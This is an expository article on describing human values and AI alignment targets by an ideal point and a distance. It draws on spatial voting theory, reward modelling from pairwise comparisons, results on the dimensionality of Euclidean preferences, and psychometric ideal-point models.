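# Value alignment as distance from an ideal point

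## What does it mean to describe values by an ideal point and a distance?

Value alignment is the task of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in accordance with human values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides it into a technical part, encoding values in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and a normative part, deciding which values those should be. Designers might want a system to follow a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences the person's choices reveal, the person's real interests, or moral principles. Whichever they choose is the alignment target. Gabriel illustrates why the choice matters with King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched would turn to gold was granted literally.

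Political scientists and psychologists often describe a person's preferences by an ideal point. They represent the options as positions in a space, mark the position the person would like best, and predict that the person will prefer whichever of two options is nearer to it. If human values have this form, then misalignment is a distance, and developers improve a system by moving its behaviour closer to the ideal point. This form would suit machine learning, which largely consists of minimising a single number, but that is not evidence that values have it. Describing values this way also requires specific assumptions, which are easiest to see in a small example.

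### The spatial model

An option is anything that a person might rank: an outcome, a policy, an AI system's answer or a way for the system to behave. People judge options by their features. Take each feature as an axis, and the result is a value space in which every option is a point. The ideal point, written a, is the position in that space that the person would like best. Utility, the number that represents how much the person likes an option x, falls as x moves away from a. A common formula is

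u(x) = −‖x − a‖²

where ‖x − a‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two points. Utility is zero at the ideal point and negative everywhere else.

Suppose a user asks an assistant about a worrying symptom and cares only about the answer's candour and caution, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The user's ideal answer is at (7, 6), fairly frank and with a fair number of warnings. The assistant can give three answers.

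| Answer | Candour | Caution | Squared distance from (7, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 2² + 0² = 4 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 0² + 3² = 9 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 2² + 1² = 5 |

So the user ranks A first, then C, then B. Answer B comes last even though it is exactly as candid as the user wants, because its single miss of three points gives a squared distance of 9, while C's misses of two points and one point give 5.

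That result depends on the metric, which is the rule that gives the distance between two points, including the weight on each axis. If we add up the misses without squaring them, B and C tie at 3. If we keep the squares but multiply the candour term by a weight w, the distances for A, B and C become 4w, 9 and 4w + 1. B then ranks above C when w is greater than 2, and above A when w is greater than 2.25. Two users can therefore share an ideal point and disagree about which answer is best. But no positive weight puts C above A, because both miss on candour by two points and only C misses on caution.

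In this last comparison, the formula is based on the assumption that being two points too blunt, like A, is as bad as being two points too guarded, like C. Single-peakedness is an older, weaker assumption that doesn't require this symmetry. Preferences on an ordered line are single-peaked if they have one best position and fall steadily as one moves away from it on either side. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) explains that single-peakedness implies a preference for the nearer of two options only when both are on the same side of the ideal point. A user who minds bluntness far more than reticence can therefore have single-peaked preferences and still choose C over A. Miller reserves the name "Euclidean" for the stronger case in which nearness decides every comparison, which is the only case where the ideal point and the metric together determine the whole ranking.

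Some preferences are monotone, meaning that more of the feature is always better or always worse, so they have no peak inside the range. The psychologist Amos Tversky gave money and pain as examples in a memoir of his colleague Clyde Coombs. He contrasted them with temperature, where most people like something in between and differ about how warm it should be (Tversky (1992), in *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*).

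The two forms are easy to confuse. A second user, who always wants more candour and more caution, would also put A first, because A has the highest score on both axes. The two users disagree only about an answer at, say, (10, 10). The monotone user considers it the best answer possible, but the user with an ideal point at (7, 6) considers it worse than B, because its squared distance from that point is 9 + 16 = 25. Comparisons among options that all fall short of the supposed peak, or are only a little past it, cannot show whether there is a peak.

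Psychologists who build questionnaires have met the same problem. In a test of ability, a more able person is more likely to get any given item right, which is a monotone relation. Attitudes often work differently. A political moderate agrees most with moderate statements and less with statements further out on either side. Yet according to *Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs* (Tay and Ng, 2018), most questionnaires on attitudes and personality use monotone models, largely because they are simpler to score. When analysts apply a standard monotone method to answers that come from ideal points on one line, they recover that line plus a second axis that is an artefact of the method. The number of axes that people's values seem to have can therefore depend on which model the analyst assumed.

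### Shops, committees and legislatures

The spatial model began with *Stability in Competition* (Hotelling, 1929), which imagined two sellers and evenly spread buyers along a line, "which may be Main Street in a town". Each buyer bears a fixed cost per unit of distance to carry the goods home. The second seller to arrive does best by setting up close to the first, on the side with more customers. Hotelling then noted that distance need not be geographical. If two merchants sell cider of different sourness and each buyer wants a particular sourness, the buyer's loss from getting the wrong cider replaces the transport cost. He went on to consider spaces with three or more dimensions, and also politics, where he thought the same tendency explained why the Republican and Democratic platforms looked so alike. The paper already contains most of the spatial model, except that its transport cost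 grows in proportion to distance rather than to the square of distance.

Anthony Downs drew on these remarks in 1957 to argue that two parties competing for a majority converge on the centre. Duncan Black had already formalized the idea for committees in work published in 1948. He represented motions as points on a line, gave each member single-peaked preferences over them, and showed that the median member's ideal point beats every other motion under majority rule. Enelow and Hinich later separated the two problems in their *Introduction* (1990) to a volume of essays, writing that voters in committees choose among policies, whereas in elections the candidates are the active party and the voters play a fixed role. Value alignment resembles the election more than the committee, since developers move the system while the users' ideal points stay fixed.

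Hotelling and Black took the line as known, but Coombs's method of unfolding, which he published in 1950, infers it from people's rankings alone. If the line is a strip of paper with the options marked on it, folding it at a person's ideal point puts the options in order of their distance from the fold, which is that person's ranking. Unfolding works backwards, from many people's rankings to the strip. It can succeed because a line permits only some rankings. For example, someone whose preferences follow distance on a line cannot rank the middle of three options last because, as Tversky explains, no point on the line is closer to both ends than to the centre.

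The three answers show how this restriction can rule out a single axis. Suppose two more users measure distance as the original user does, one with an ideal point at (5, 4) and the other at (8, 3). The first ranks the answers C, B, A, at squared distances of 1, 5 and 20. The second ranks them B, A, C, at squared distances of 1, 10 and 13. A list of a group's rankings of the same options is called a preference profile, and the profile here is A-C-B, C-B-A and B-A-C. Each answer comes last for one of the users, so whichever answer we put in the middle of a line, one user has ranked it last. No single axis can therefore account for all three rankings. Someone could work this out from the rankings alone, without knowing anything about candour or caution.

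Coombs also argued that preferences have peaks because most choices mix a benefit with a cost, and good things satiate while bad things escalate. The first frank sentence about a symptom helps the user a lot and the tenth adds little, while each further blunt remark alarms the user more than the one before. Because the benefit levels off and the cost grows ever faster, the benefit minus the cost rises to one peak and then falls. Working with the demographer Lolagene Coombs on family size, he found that in every country they studied, an ideal number of children and an ideal balance between the sexes described people's preferences better than an ideal number of boys and an ideal number of girls. Both sets of axes describe the same families, but an ideal point can fit a person's preferences well on one set and poorly on the other.

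Political scientists have since used the model to measure legislators' positions. *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data* (Clinton, Jackman and Rivers, 2004) gives each legislator an ideal point and each vote two positions, one for Yea and one for Nay. A legislator's utility for either position is minus its squared distance from the ideal point, plus a random error, and the legislator votes for whichever has the higher utility. The researchers observe only the votes and estimate all the positions from them. For the 106th US House of Representatives, which sat from 1999 to 2001, a single axis was enough to classify 89.9% of 444,326 individual votes correctly. That is impressive, even allowing for the lopsided votes in the data, which are easy to predict. The votes do not determine where zero lies or how long a unit is, so the researchers have to choose both, for instance by placing the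 liberal senator Edward Kennedy at −1 and the conservative Jesse Helms at +1.

### Learning a score from comparisons

Developers of AI assistants also infer preferences from choices, though the usual method is not stated in terms of an ideal point. In the method described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a language model first learns to imitate good answers that people have written. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's answers, because qualities such as tone or safety are hard to capture in one correct answer, and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write the ideal one. In one pair from PRISM, a collection of such judgements, a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that the user should check a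 recent source. The user preferred the longer answer, perhaps because of the name or perhaps because of the advice, but the comparison records only which answer was preferred.

From many such outcomes developers train a reward model, a model that gives an AI system's answers a score. They usually take a language model, remove its final layer and put in its place a component that produces one number. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, connects the numbers with the judgements. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

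P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two answers have equal scores, the probability that an annotator prefers the first is one half, and it approaches 1 as the first answer's score rises further above the second's. The reward model is trained to give the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. Without the penalty, the assistant may exploit flaws in the reward model to raise its score. The penalty also measures distance, but from an earlier version of the assistant rather than from anyone's ideal.

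The formula can be combined with the spatial model by using minus the squared distance as the score, which gives A, B and C scores of −4, −9 and −5. The user then prefers A to C with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, and A to B with a probability above 99%. Clinton and colleagues make the same calculation for a legislator in the variant of their model that has a slightly different distribution of errors. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) accordingly treats the difference between two rewards as a proxy for a difference between two distances.

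A reward model need not have an ideal point. It can assign scores in any pattern, peaked or not, so good predictions from the Bradley–Terry formula are not evidence of an ideal point. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the score is a weighted sum of features that the language model has learned. This sum is monotone in each feature, so the score can peak at an intermediate level of candour only if the features are curved functions of candour, which they may well be in a large network.

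Comparisons also leave the zero of the scale undetermined. If we add 100 to every score, so that A, B and C score 96, 91 and 95, no probability changes, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Yet B, which looked more than twice as bad as A on the original scale, now looks only about five per cent worse. The spatial model has a natural zero at the ideal point, but this comes from assuming that such a point exists, not from the comparisons.

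### Three claims in one question

Whether an ideal point and a distance can describe the values an AI system should follow depends on three questions: whether one person's values have this form, whether one point can serve for many people, and whether distance from the ideal measures how bad a departure is. Answering one does not settle the others, so the following sections examine each.

The evidence so far is mostly about one person's preferences, and about preferences of a particular kind. Enelow and Hinich, in *The Spatial Theory of Voting*, base the theory on self-interested choice. We can easily accept that cider buyers have a favourite degree of sourness. It is less obvious that people have a favourite degree of honesty, rather than wanting as much of it as they can get. Some moral considerations also don't seem like positions on an axis. Gabriel describes rights as claims that limit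 what others may do to a person, and that resist aggregation. If an answer violates somebody's right to privacy, it is not clear that more candour elsewhere can bring it back towards the ideal. Under the formula, however, a small enough loss on one axis can always be offset by a gain on another, unless all the other axes are already at their ideal values.

Even if every user has an ideal point, the group may not. The three users above each prefer a different answer, so an assistant that gives everyone the same answer will disappoint two of them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes that researchers traditionally frame alignment as if a single reward captured everyone's interests. It adds that a family of models can explain each individual's choices and still contain no model that explains the population's choices. For example, each person's choices may fit the Bradley–Terry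 formula even though the group's average choices do not. Some researchers respond by giving up the single reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes methods that sort annotators into clusters with a reward for each, and others that estimate a separate reward for every user from a handful of choices. A developer who still wants a single ideal point has to say whose it is, or what rule makes it represent everyone.

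Measuring how bad an option is requires more of the model than ranking the options correctly. Any formula in which utility falls with distance ranks A, C and B in the same order, whether the loss grows with the distance, with its square or in some other way. But the formulas differ in how much worse they make each step. Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting*, give the example of a legislator who wants no new F-22 fighters and must choose between building 1,000 and building 998. With a squared loss, the difference between the two options is 1,000² − 998² = 3,996, compared with 236 for the choice between 60 and 58. With a Gaussian curve, which has a bell shape that flattens out in the tails, the legislator hardly cares whether the number is 1,000 or 998.

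Carroll and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two curves to votes in the US Congress and found that it was very nearly Gaussian for almost all of the institution's history, though they acknowledge that this result depends on assumptions about the random part of voting. The choice of curve made relatively little difference to their estimates of the legislators' ideal points. Researchers can therefore know fairly well what a person wants most and still be badly wrong about how much the person minds a large departure from it. With AI systems, the large departures are the ones to worry about, and a reward model is little help in judging them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, advises testing a reward model by its accuracy on fresh comparisons and by the behaviour it produces, and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

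## Which preferences can be represented by distances at all?

One person's ranking of a finite list of options nearly always fits the spatial model. If we put the ideal point at 0 on a line, the favourite option at 1, the next at 2 and so on, distance from 0 reproduces the ranking. The same construction works for medical answers, moral principles and brands of soap, so we learn nothing about any of them from the fit. It requires only that the person can compare every pair of options and that the comparisons are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. No metric can represent a person who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, because x would have to be nearer the ideal point than y, y nearer than z, and z nearer than x.

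The bare claim that distances can describe a person's values is therefore almost empty. It gains content if the axes have meanings that do not depend on the ranking, if many people have to share one space, if the space has few dimensions, or if the model correctly predicts how people rank options that the analyst did not use to build it.

### Fixed axes and new options

The assistant's three answers about the worrying symptom are at A (9, 6), B (7, 3) and C (5, 5) on the axes of candour and caution. Even with these positions fixed in advance, every ranking of the three answers fits the model. Bulteau and Chen (2022) point out in *2-Dimensional Euclidean Preferences* that if three options do not lie on one straight line, the plane contains an ideal point for each of the six possible rankings.

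If we add a fourth answer, D, at (7, 5), inside the triangle formed by A, B and C, no ideal point makes D the worst answer. If a user preferred A, B and C to D, we could draw a circle around the user's ideal point with those three inside it and D outside. This is impossible, because a circle that contains the corners of a triangle contains the whole triangle. Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová (2023), in *Algorithmic Recognition of 2-Euclidean Preferences*, prove the general version, that nobody ranks an option last if it lies between others. Weighting the axes differently only stretches the picture, so D stays inside the triangle. The model therefore predicts that no user will rank D last, and a single user who did would refute that prediction.

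Of the 24 possible rankings of four answers, six put D last, which leaves 18. In 1960 Joseph Bennett and William Hays worked out how many different rankings one arrangement of m options can produce at most. On a line the ranking changes only when the ideal point crosses the midpoint between two options, so the maximum is the number of pairs plus one, or m(m − 1)/2 + 1. For a plane, Dvořák, Pokorný and colleagues (2025), in *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences*, give the formula

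m(3m − 10)(m + 1)(m − 1)/24 + m(m − 1) + 1

which comes to 18 for four options.

| Options | All possible rankings | Most on a line | Most in a plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 7 | 18 |
| 5 | 120 | 11 | 46 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 46 | 916 |

With ten options at known positions in a plane, only about one in 4,000 possible rankings is compatible with any ideal point. If a person's ranking is one of these, that is evidence for the model, unless the analyst chose the positions after seeing the ranking.

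Elections allow a test of this kind, because researchers can estimate the candidates' positions separately. One vote can't contradict the model, since there is always an ideal point closer to the chosen candidate than to the others, but there may be no single ideal point that fits the same person's votes in several elections. Henry and Mourifié formally tested the spatial model on three US national elections in *Euclidean revealed preferences* (2013) and strongly rejected it in all three. This is compatible with the model's high accuracy for votes in Congress, because a statistical test can reject a model whose errors are fairly small. The roll-call researchers also had more freedom to fit the model, because they estimated the positions from the votes themselves.

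### Several people in one space

When several people share a space, each has their own ideal point, but the options have the same positions for everyone. Suppose three people rank three options, from best to worst, as abc, bca and cab. These are the rankings from the earlier example of three users, with the options renamed, so no single line can represent all three.

They do fit in a plane. In Bulteau and Chen's coordinates, a is at (0, 2), b at (2, −1) and c at (−2, −1).

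| Ranking | Ideal point | Distance to a | Distance to b | Distance to c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | (2, 2) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| bca | (1, −1) | 3.16 | 1 | 3 |
| cab | (−2, 0) | 2.83 | 4.12 | 1 |

The other three rankings fit as well, so two axes can accommodate any group's preferences over three options, however much its members disagree. (Majority rule goes round in a circle with these three rankings, but that is a difficulty about choosing for a group and does not affect the fit.)

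Bogomolnaia and Laslier (2004) proved in *Euclidean preferences* that min{n, m − 1} dimensions are always enough to represent the preferences of n people over m options by distances. The bounds n and m − 1 each come from a different way of placing the points.

For m − 1 dimensions, we can put the options at the corners of an equilateral triangle, a regular tetrahedron or the equivalent shape in more dimensions. The centre is equally far from every corner, and a small step away from it in a suitable direction produces any ranking we like. For n dimensions, we give each person an axis and use the negative of an option's place in that person's ranking as its coordinate. Zeitlin and Coupette (2025) illustrate this in *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms* with two people and five options. An option ranked first by the first person and fourth by the second goes at (−1, −4), and the first person's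 ideal point goes at (10, 0). If a person's ideal point is far enough out along their own axis, a difference of one place in their ranking affects the distance more than any difference in the other person's ranking.

The second construction shows that the guarantee provides little evidence about people's values. Its axes are the rankings themselves, so the space only copies the data, and a new person with a new ranking may need a new axis. A developer could fit the rankings of a million users this way and learn nothing new about what those users care about.

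Some profiles need many dimensions. In the standard example, each person's ranking is the previous person's with the favourite moved to the bottom, as in abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc. Bogomolnaia and Laslier showed that a circular pattern like this, with k people and k options, does not fit in k − 2 dimensions or fewer. With four options in a plane, every option is last for somebody, so, as before, none can lie inside the triangle formed by the others. The options would have to be the corners of a four-sided figure, and a longer calculation excludes that too.

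Such preferences can arise in ordinary situations, such as when colleagues around the world each want a call as early as possible in their own day. With 24 colleagues and 24 hours to rank, the spatial model needs 23 dimensions, although each person's ranking depends only on the hour at which their day starts. A large number of dimensions can therefore mean that distance is the wrong description, rather than that the preferences are complicated.

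Preferences are easier to represent by distances when the group is small. *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences* (Peters, 2016) reports that if nobody is indifferent between two options, the smallest number of dimensions that suffices for every profile (one ranking per person) of n people and m options lies between min{n − 1, m − 1} and min{n, m − 1}. Bulteau and Chen showed that a plane is enough for three people and up to seven options by having a computer find positions for all 12.7 million relevant profiles. With eight options, a plane cannot represent a profile in which each person ranks one central option fifth and, for every nonempty subgroup of the three people, there is an option that exactly that subgroup prefers to the central one.

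### Random rankings

Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre (2022), in *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model*, asked how common profiles that do not fit would be if each person's ranking were drawn at random, with every ranking equally likely. They could not count all of these profiles, so they calculated a lower bound from the circular pattern alone.

With four options in a plane, distances cannot represent a profile that contains all four of the rankings abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc. If rankings are random, each of these has a 1 in 24 chance of being a given person's. Among 100 people, the chance that all four appear is about 94%, so at least that share of profiles do not fit. Thorburn and colleagues find that almost no profile fits when the dimensions are few compared with both the people and the options, and adding people appears to move the share that do not fit towards 100%.

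The guaranteed minimum share of preference profiles that cannot be represented by distances can be far below the actual share. For ten people and six options in a plane, the minimum is only about 1%. Escoffier and colleagues generated 10,000 random profiles of each size. With six options, nearly all the profiles stopped fitting as the number of people rose from five to seven. With eight options, this happened between four and six people.

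A model that does not fit exactly may still be close enough to use. To measure the error, Thorburn and colleagues imagine fitting the best possible model to a group with at least as many distinct rankings as the space can hold. They then take a new person with a random ranking and find the most similar ranking that the model can represent. The error is the share of pairs of options that the two rankings put in opposite orders. In the example with answers A to D, 18 of the 24 rankings have no error. The other six put D last, and swapping D with the answer just above it makes each ranking representable, so one of its six pairs of answers is in the wrong order. The average error is therefore 6/24 × 1/6, or about 4%.

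In some of the cases that Thorburn and colleagues computed, the average error is at least 7%. Two rankings chosen at random disagree on half of all pairs. With ten options, an error of 7% means about three of the 45 pairs are in the wrong order. How much this matters depends on which pairs they are. A mistake about the two worst answers hardly matters to a user who will see only the best one. The true error may be larger, since 7% is a lower bound.

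The result also covers scores with no visible ideal point. Suppose a system ranks options by how far they lie in some direction, as a weighted sum of features does. Thorburn and colleagues note that this gives the same order as nearness to an ideal point very far away in that direction. Linear scores therefore face the same limits on what they can represent in a few dimensions. A spatial model can therefore also fit monotone preferences very well by placing the ideal point far beyond any option on offer, so an analyst who wants to show that people's preferences have a peak has to check where the estimated ideal points lie.

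### Real opinions

People who grow up with the same arguments, laws and religions tend to agree about a great deal, and nearly everyone would find most possible rankings of ten moral options absurd. Some rankings are therefore more likely than others, and Thorburn and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how this would change their bounds.

The assumption matters less for exact fit than one might expect. If only one person in a thousand holds each of the four circular rankings and everyone else agrees perfectly, a group of 10,000 people still has a more than 99.9% chance of including all four, in which case its profile does not fit in a plane. But the average error is tiny, because the model represents almost everyone's ranking correctly. Correlated opinions can make a spatial model much more accurate without making it exactly true, so a 7% error for random rankings should not be read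 as a forecast of the error for human values.

Exact fit is also rare in real rankings. Dvořák and colleagues tested 7,743 profiles from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and found that 7,300 do not fit in a plane and 383 do, with 60 undecided. Escoffier and colleagues, working with nearly the same data, observed that most of the profiles that fit have so few people or options that they would fit whatever the preferences were. About half of the collection comes from a single data set on sports seasons, and much of the rest records races or music charts, so these results are little evidence of what people value.

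The share of people whose rankings fit in a plane is a more useful measure. Escoffier and colleagues looked for a large subgroup that fits in each profile. On average, they could keep at least 87% of the people with five options, around 60% with six or seven, and 42% with eight. The true shares may be higher, because their search was not guaranteed to find the largest subgroup. The standard is also strict, since one misplaced pair excludes a person.

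A study of the 2002 Irish general election tested voters' rankings for single-peakedness, a weaker requirement than representation by distances. In Dublin West, the best single left–right axis accounted for only 2.87% of voters' full rankings, while the best two axes accounted for 65.7%. In Dublin North, the figures were 0.38% and 47.3%. For human values, it makes sense to ask how much each extra axis improves predictions about people and options the analyst has not yet seen.

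### Finding the positions

An analyst who has only the rankings must find positions for the people and the options. If option a lies to the left of option b on a line, a person prefers a exactly when the person's ideal point is to the left of the midpoint between a and b, which is a linear condition. Once the order along the line is known, linear programming can find positions that fit the rankings or show that none exist. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) traces the first efficient method to Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne in 1994. Later methods differ mainly in how they find the order. One looks for an axis on which everyone is single-peaked, and another starts by putting the people in order.

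With two or more dimensions, the conditions multiply unknown coordinates of people by unknown coordinates of options, and the problem becomes far harder. Peters proved that it is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The problem is therefore NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, including many with no known fast general method. Some profiles fit only if the coordinates have exponentially many digits. No finite list of forbidden patterns is enough to recognise every profile that doesn't fit.

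These results concern the worst cases. When Peters ran a leading solver on real profiles from PrefLib, it could not settle any non-trivial one within an hour. Dvořák and colleagues later settled 98.7% of the collection in under a second each, largely by searching for simple obstacles such as the eight-option pattern. It is usually quick to show that a real profile does not fit. But if a program reports a poor fit without such a proof, the analyst may not know whether the preferences allow no better arrangement or the program missed one.

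Ties cause another problem, because if equal distances can represent any preference, every profile fits in a plane with all the people at the centre of a circle and all the options on its edge. Peters's definition excludes this arrangement by requiring each person to be strictly nearer to the option they prefer. Programs that search for a small overall error don't impose this requirement and sometimes move towards such an arrangement, where the fit looks excellent although the distances contain no information.

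### Other ways of measuring distance

Everything so far has used straight-line distance, apart from weights on the axes. Other norms, which are rules for measuring the length of a step in a space, may suit some values better. A common family, the p-norms, combines the misses on the separate axes as

‖x‖ₚ = (|x₁|ᵖ + … + |x_d|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2, this is the ordinary Euclidean distance. With p = 1, the misses add up. As p grows, the largest miss counts for more, and at p = ∞ only that miss counts. This last case might suit a user who judges an answer by its worst feature.

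Zeitlin and Coupette showed that min{n, m − 1} dimensions are enough to represent any profile under every p-norm, extending earlier proofs for particular values of p. Their construction with one axis per person has to put the ideal points further and further out as p falls towards 1. It fails at p = 1, where an earlier, quite different construction works. They also proved that any two people's rankings fit in a plane under any norm, including norms that are not p-norms. They conjecture that min{n, m − 1} dimensions are enough for any number of people under any norm, which Zeitlin and Coupette (2026) still listed as an open problem at a conference in May 2026.

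A proof would extend the guarantee without making the model more informative, because the guarantee already allows far more dimensions than anyone would want to use. Knowing whether some other norm describes people's values in fewer dimensions would be more useful for alignment, but Zeitlin and Coupette leave that question open.

Under any norm, the points within a given distance of the ideal form a convex region, so an option that lies between two others can never be worse than both. Some people's preferences violate this. For example, a patient might accept an assistant telling the whole truth about a diagnosis or openly refusing to discuss it, but find a half-truth worse than either. If the only axis is how much the assistant reveals, no ideal point and no norm can represent those preferences. An analyst could make them fit by adding a second axis for honesty, on which the half-truth scores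 badly. But if the analyst may add an axis whenever someone's preferences do not fit, the model can again describe any preferences.

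## Are moral preferences single-peaked?

Whether a moral preference peaks inside the range of options often depends on the axis. Aristotle's account of virtue in the *Nicomachean Ethics* is the classic example of an inner peak. Courage lies between cowardice and rashness, and generosity between meanness and waste. If the axis is how much danger a soldier accepts, someone who agrees with Aristotle prefers an intermediate amount and thinks worse of the soldier the further he departs from it in either direction.

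Aristotle thought the best amount varied from person to person. If ten pounds of food are too much and two are too little, he writes, a trainer will not automatically prescribe six, because six may be too little for the wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner. In the terms of the spatial model, the ideal point varies with the person and the situation. He also held that some acts, such as theft and murder, have no right amount. And although a virtue lies between two vices, he regarded it as an extreme in goodness, so nobody can have too much courage. Preferences therefore peak at an intermediate level of accepted danger but increase monotonically with courage. Similarly, a user may want an answer to be only moderately blunt but as honest as possible.

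It is hard to find an axis on which preferences about harms peak between the extremes. Someone who prefers ten deaths to twenty also prefers five to ten and none to five.

### An ideal at the end of the range

Preferences about deaths still count as single-peaked. The definition does not require options on both sides of the peak, so zero deaths can be the peak, and distance from zero ranks outcomes correctly. Calling zero an ideal point is harmless, but it adds nothing to the claim that fewer deaths are better, because there are no options below zero to test whether preference declines on that side.

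This works because deaths have a natural minimum, but lives saved and happiness have no natural maximum. If a charity can save 100, 200 or 300 people, a donor's best option is 300 until someone finds a way to save 400. A point that moves whenever a better option turns up reflects the options rather than the donor's values, so it would be more accurate to say that the donor has a preferred direction and no ideal point.

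Monotone values can also produce an inner peak when they conflict, as in Coombs's account of benefits and costs. Suppose a voter wants short journeys and few road deaths. Let v be the speed limit in tens of kilometres per hour, and suppose that the voter values the time saved at 12v and the harm from accidents at v². Then

u(v) = 12v − v² = 36 − (v − 6)²

which is exactly the spatial model with an ideal point at 60 km/h, even though the voter's ideal number of deaths is zero. A voter who gives accidents twice the weight has a utility of 12v − 2v² = 18 − 2(v − 3)² and an ideal limit of 30 km/h. If better brakes halve the harm at every speed, the first voter's ideal limit jumps to 120 km/h with no change in values.

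So a peak in someone's policy opinions is not evidence of a peak in their moral values. If an AI system recorded 60 km/h as what the voter values, that record would be wrong as soon as the brakes improved. Studies of policy opinions and studies of moral judgement therefore measure different things, and most research on single-peakedness concerns policy.

### Agreeing with a statement

Psychologists can model questionnaire answers with an ideal point or a monotone curve. Louis Thurstone applied the ideal-point model to attitudes in the 1920s, and Coombs developed it further. The monotone model, which Coombs named the dominance model, underlies the rating scales that Rensis Likert introduced in 1932.

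Merhof and Meiser (2024), in *Co-occurring dominance and ideal point processes*, illustrate both models with attitudes to the environment. The more people care about the environment, the more likely they are to agree that protecting it is important, as the dominance model predicts. Explaining responses to the statement that current environmental regulations are adequate requires the ideal-point model. People with moderate views may agree with it, while others reject it because they want either stricter or looser rules.

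Let d be how far the person's position lies above the statement's position. A simple dominance curve is

P(agree) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

The ideal-point curve has to allow for two kinds of disagreement. The generalized graded unfolding model, which psychologists often use for this purpose, does so by splitting the two visible answers into four hidden ones: disagreeing from below, agreeing from below, agreeing from above and disagreeing from above. In the simplest version, their relative weights are 1, e^(t+d), e^(t+2d) and e^(3d), where t is a number that sets how readily people agree. The probability of agreement is the share of the two agreeing answers:

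P(agree) = (e^(t+d) + e^(t+2d)) / (1 + e^(t+d) + e^(t+2d) + e^(3d))

With t = 2, the two curves give these probabilities.

| Person's position relative to the statement (d) | Dominance | Ideal point |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 12% |
| −2 | 12% | 53% |
| 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 53% |
| 4 | 98% | 12% |

The curves differ most for people whose attitude is much stronger than the one the statement expresses. If d is 4, agreement is almost certain under the dominance model but unlikely under the ideal-point model.

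Moral statements of both kinds are easy to write. The more people value honesty, the more they probably agree that "Honesty is important." People in the middle are likely to agree that "Lying is acceptable to spare someone's feelings, but for no other reason," while those who never lie and those who lie freely are likely to disagree.

Merhof and Meiser consider the evidence compelling that ideal-point models often describe self-reports better than dominance models do. Tay and Ng give an example from research on whether employees can be too conscientious. When researchers scored conscientiousness with an ideal-point model, they always found that job performance rose and then fell as conscientiousness increased. With dominance scoring, they found this pattern 37.5% and 75% of the time. But other research has found no practical difference between the two models, and in simulations where responses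 followed a dominance model, ideal-point scoring sometimes produced curves that weren't in the data.

An ideal-point model can also fit monotone answers, by placing the peak outside the range of respondents. A better fit is therefore convincing evidence of single-peaked preferences only if many people lie on both sides of a statement. This is less likely with Likert's method, because researchers who use it usually drop statements from the middle of the range, where ideal-point and monotone models differ most visibly.

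These findings concern personality, emotions and attitudes, so they do not settle how people respond to moral statements. Tay and Ng suggest that when the stakes are high, people may treat a questionnaire as a test of performance and answer in a more dominance-like way. Moral questions could have this effect even when the stakes are low, because most people want to appear good. Agreement can also differ from preference. Someone may agree most with the statement "I give a moderate amount to charity" because it is true of them, and still think it would be better to give more.

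### How many people have a position on one axis?

In surveys about policy, people usually have to support or oppose a proposal, which hides any peak. Suppose a person with ideal point x compares a proposal at y with the alternative at n. The difference in utility is

−(x − y)² + (x − n)² = 2(y − n)x + n² − y²

The squares of x cancel, so support for the proposal rises or falls steadily with x even though each person's preferences have a peak. Finding someone in the middle takes at least two questions. For example, a person who would neither abolish the minimum wage nor raise it to 15 dollars an hour has rejected both a conservative and a liberal proposal.

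*Moderates* (Fowler, Hill and colleagues, 2023) uses patterns of this kind to estimate how many Americans have policy opinions that fit one liberal–conservative axis. The data are the answers of more than 280,000 people to the Cooperative Congressional Election Study from 2012 to 2018, and a smaller 2010 survey of 1,300 people with 133 policy questions. A statistical model sorts respondents into three groups: people with an ideal point on the axis, people who answer as if they were tossing a coin, and people with genuine opinions that the axis does not fit.

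About 73% of respondents fell into the group with an ideal point. Anthony Fowler put the figure at about 70% in an interview with the think tank Third Way. Fowler and colleagues checked the classification with questions they had left out of the model. Centrists with an ideal point were less likely than liberals or conservatives to choose answers that under 35% of the public supported, as one would expect if they really held moderate views.

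Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in *Moderates*, object that the method makes the group too large. The model lets people with an ideal point fall anywhere on a line, but everyone whose genuine opinions do not fit the line has to share a single pattern of answers. If that pattern matches a libertarian, who is conservative on economics and liberal on social issues, then someone with the opposite combination fits neither the pattern nor the line, and the model tends to place them in the middle of the line as a moderate.

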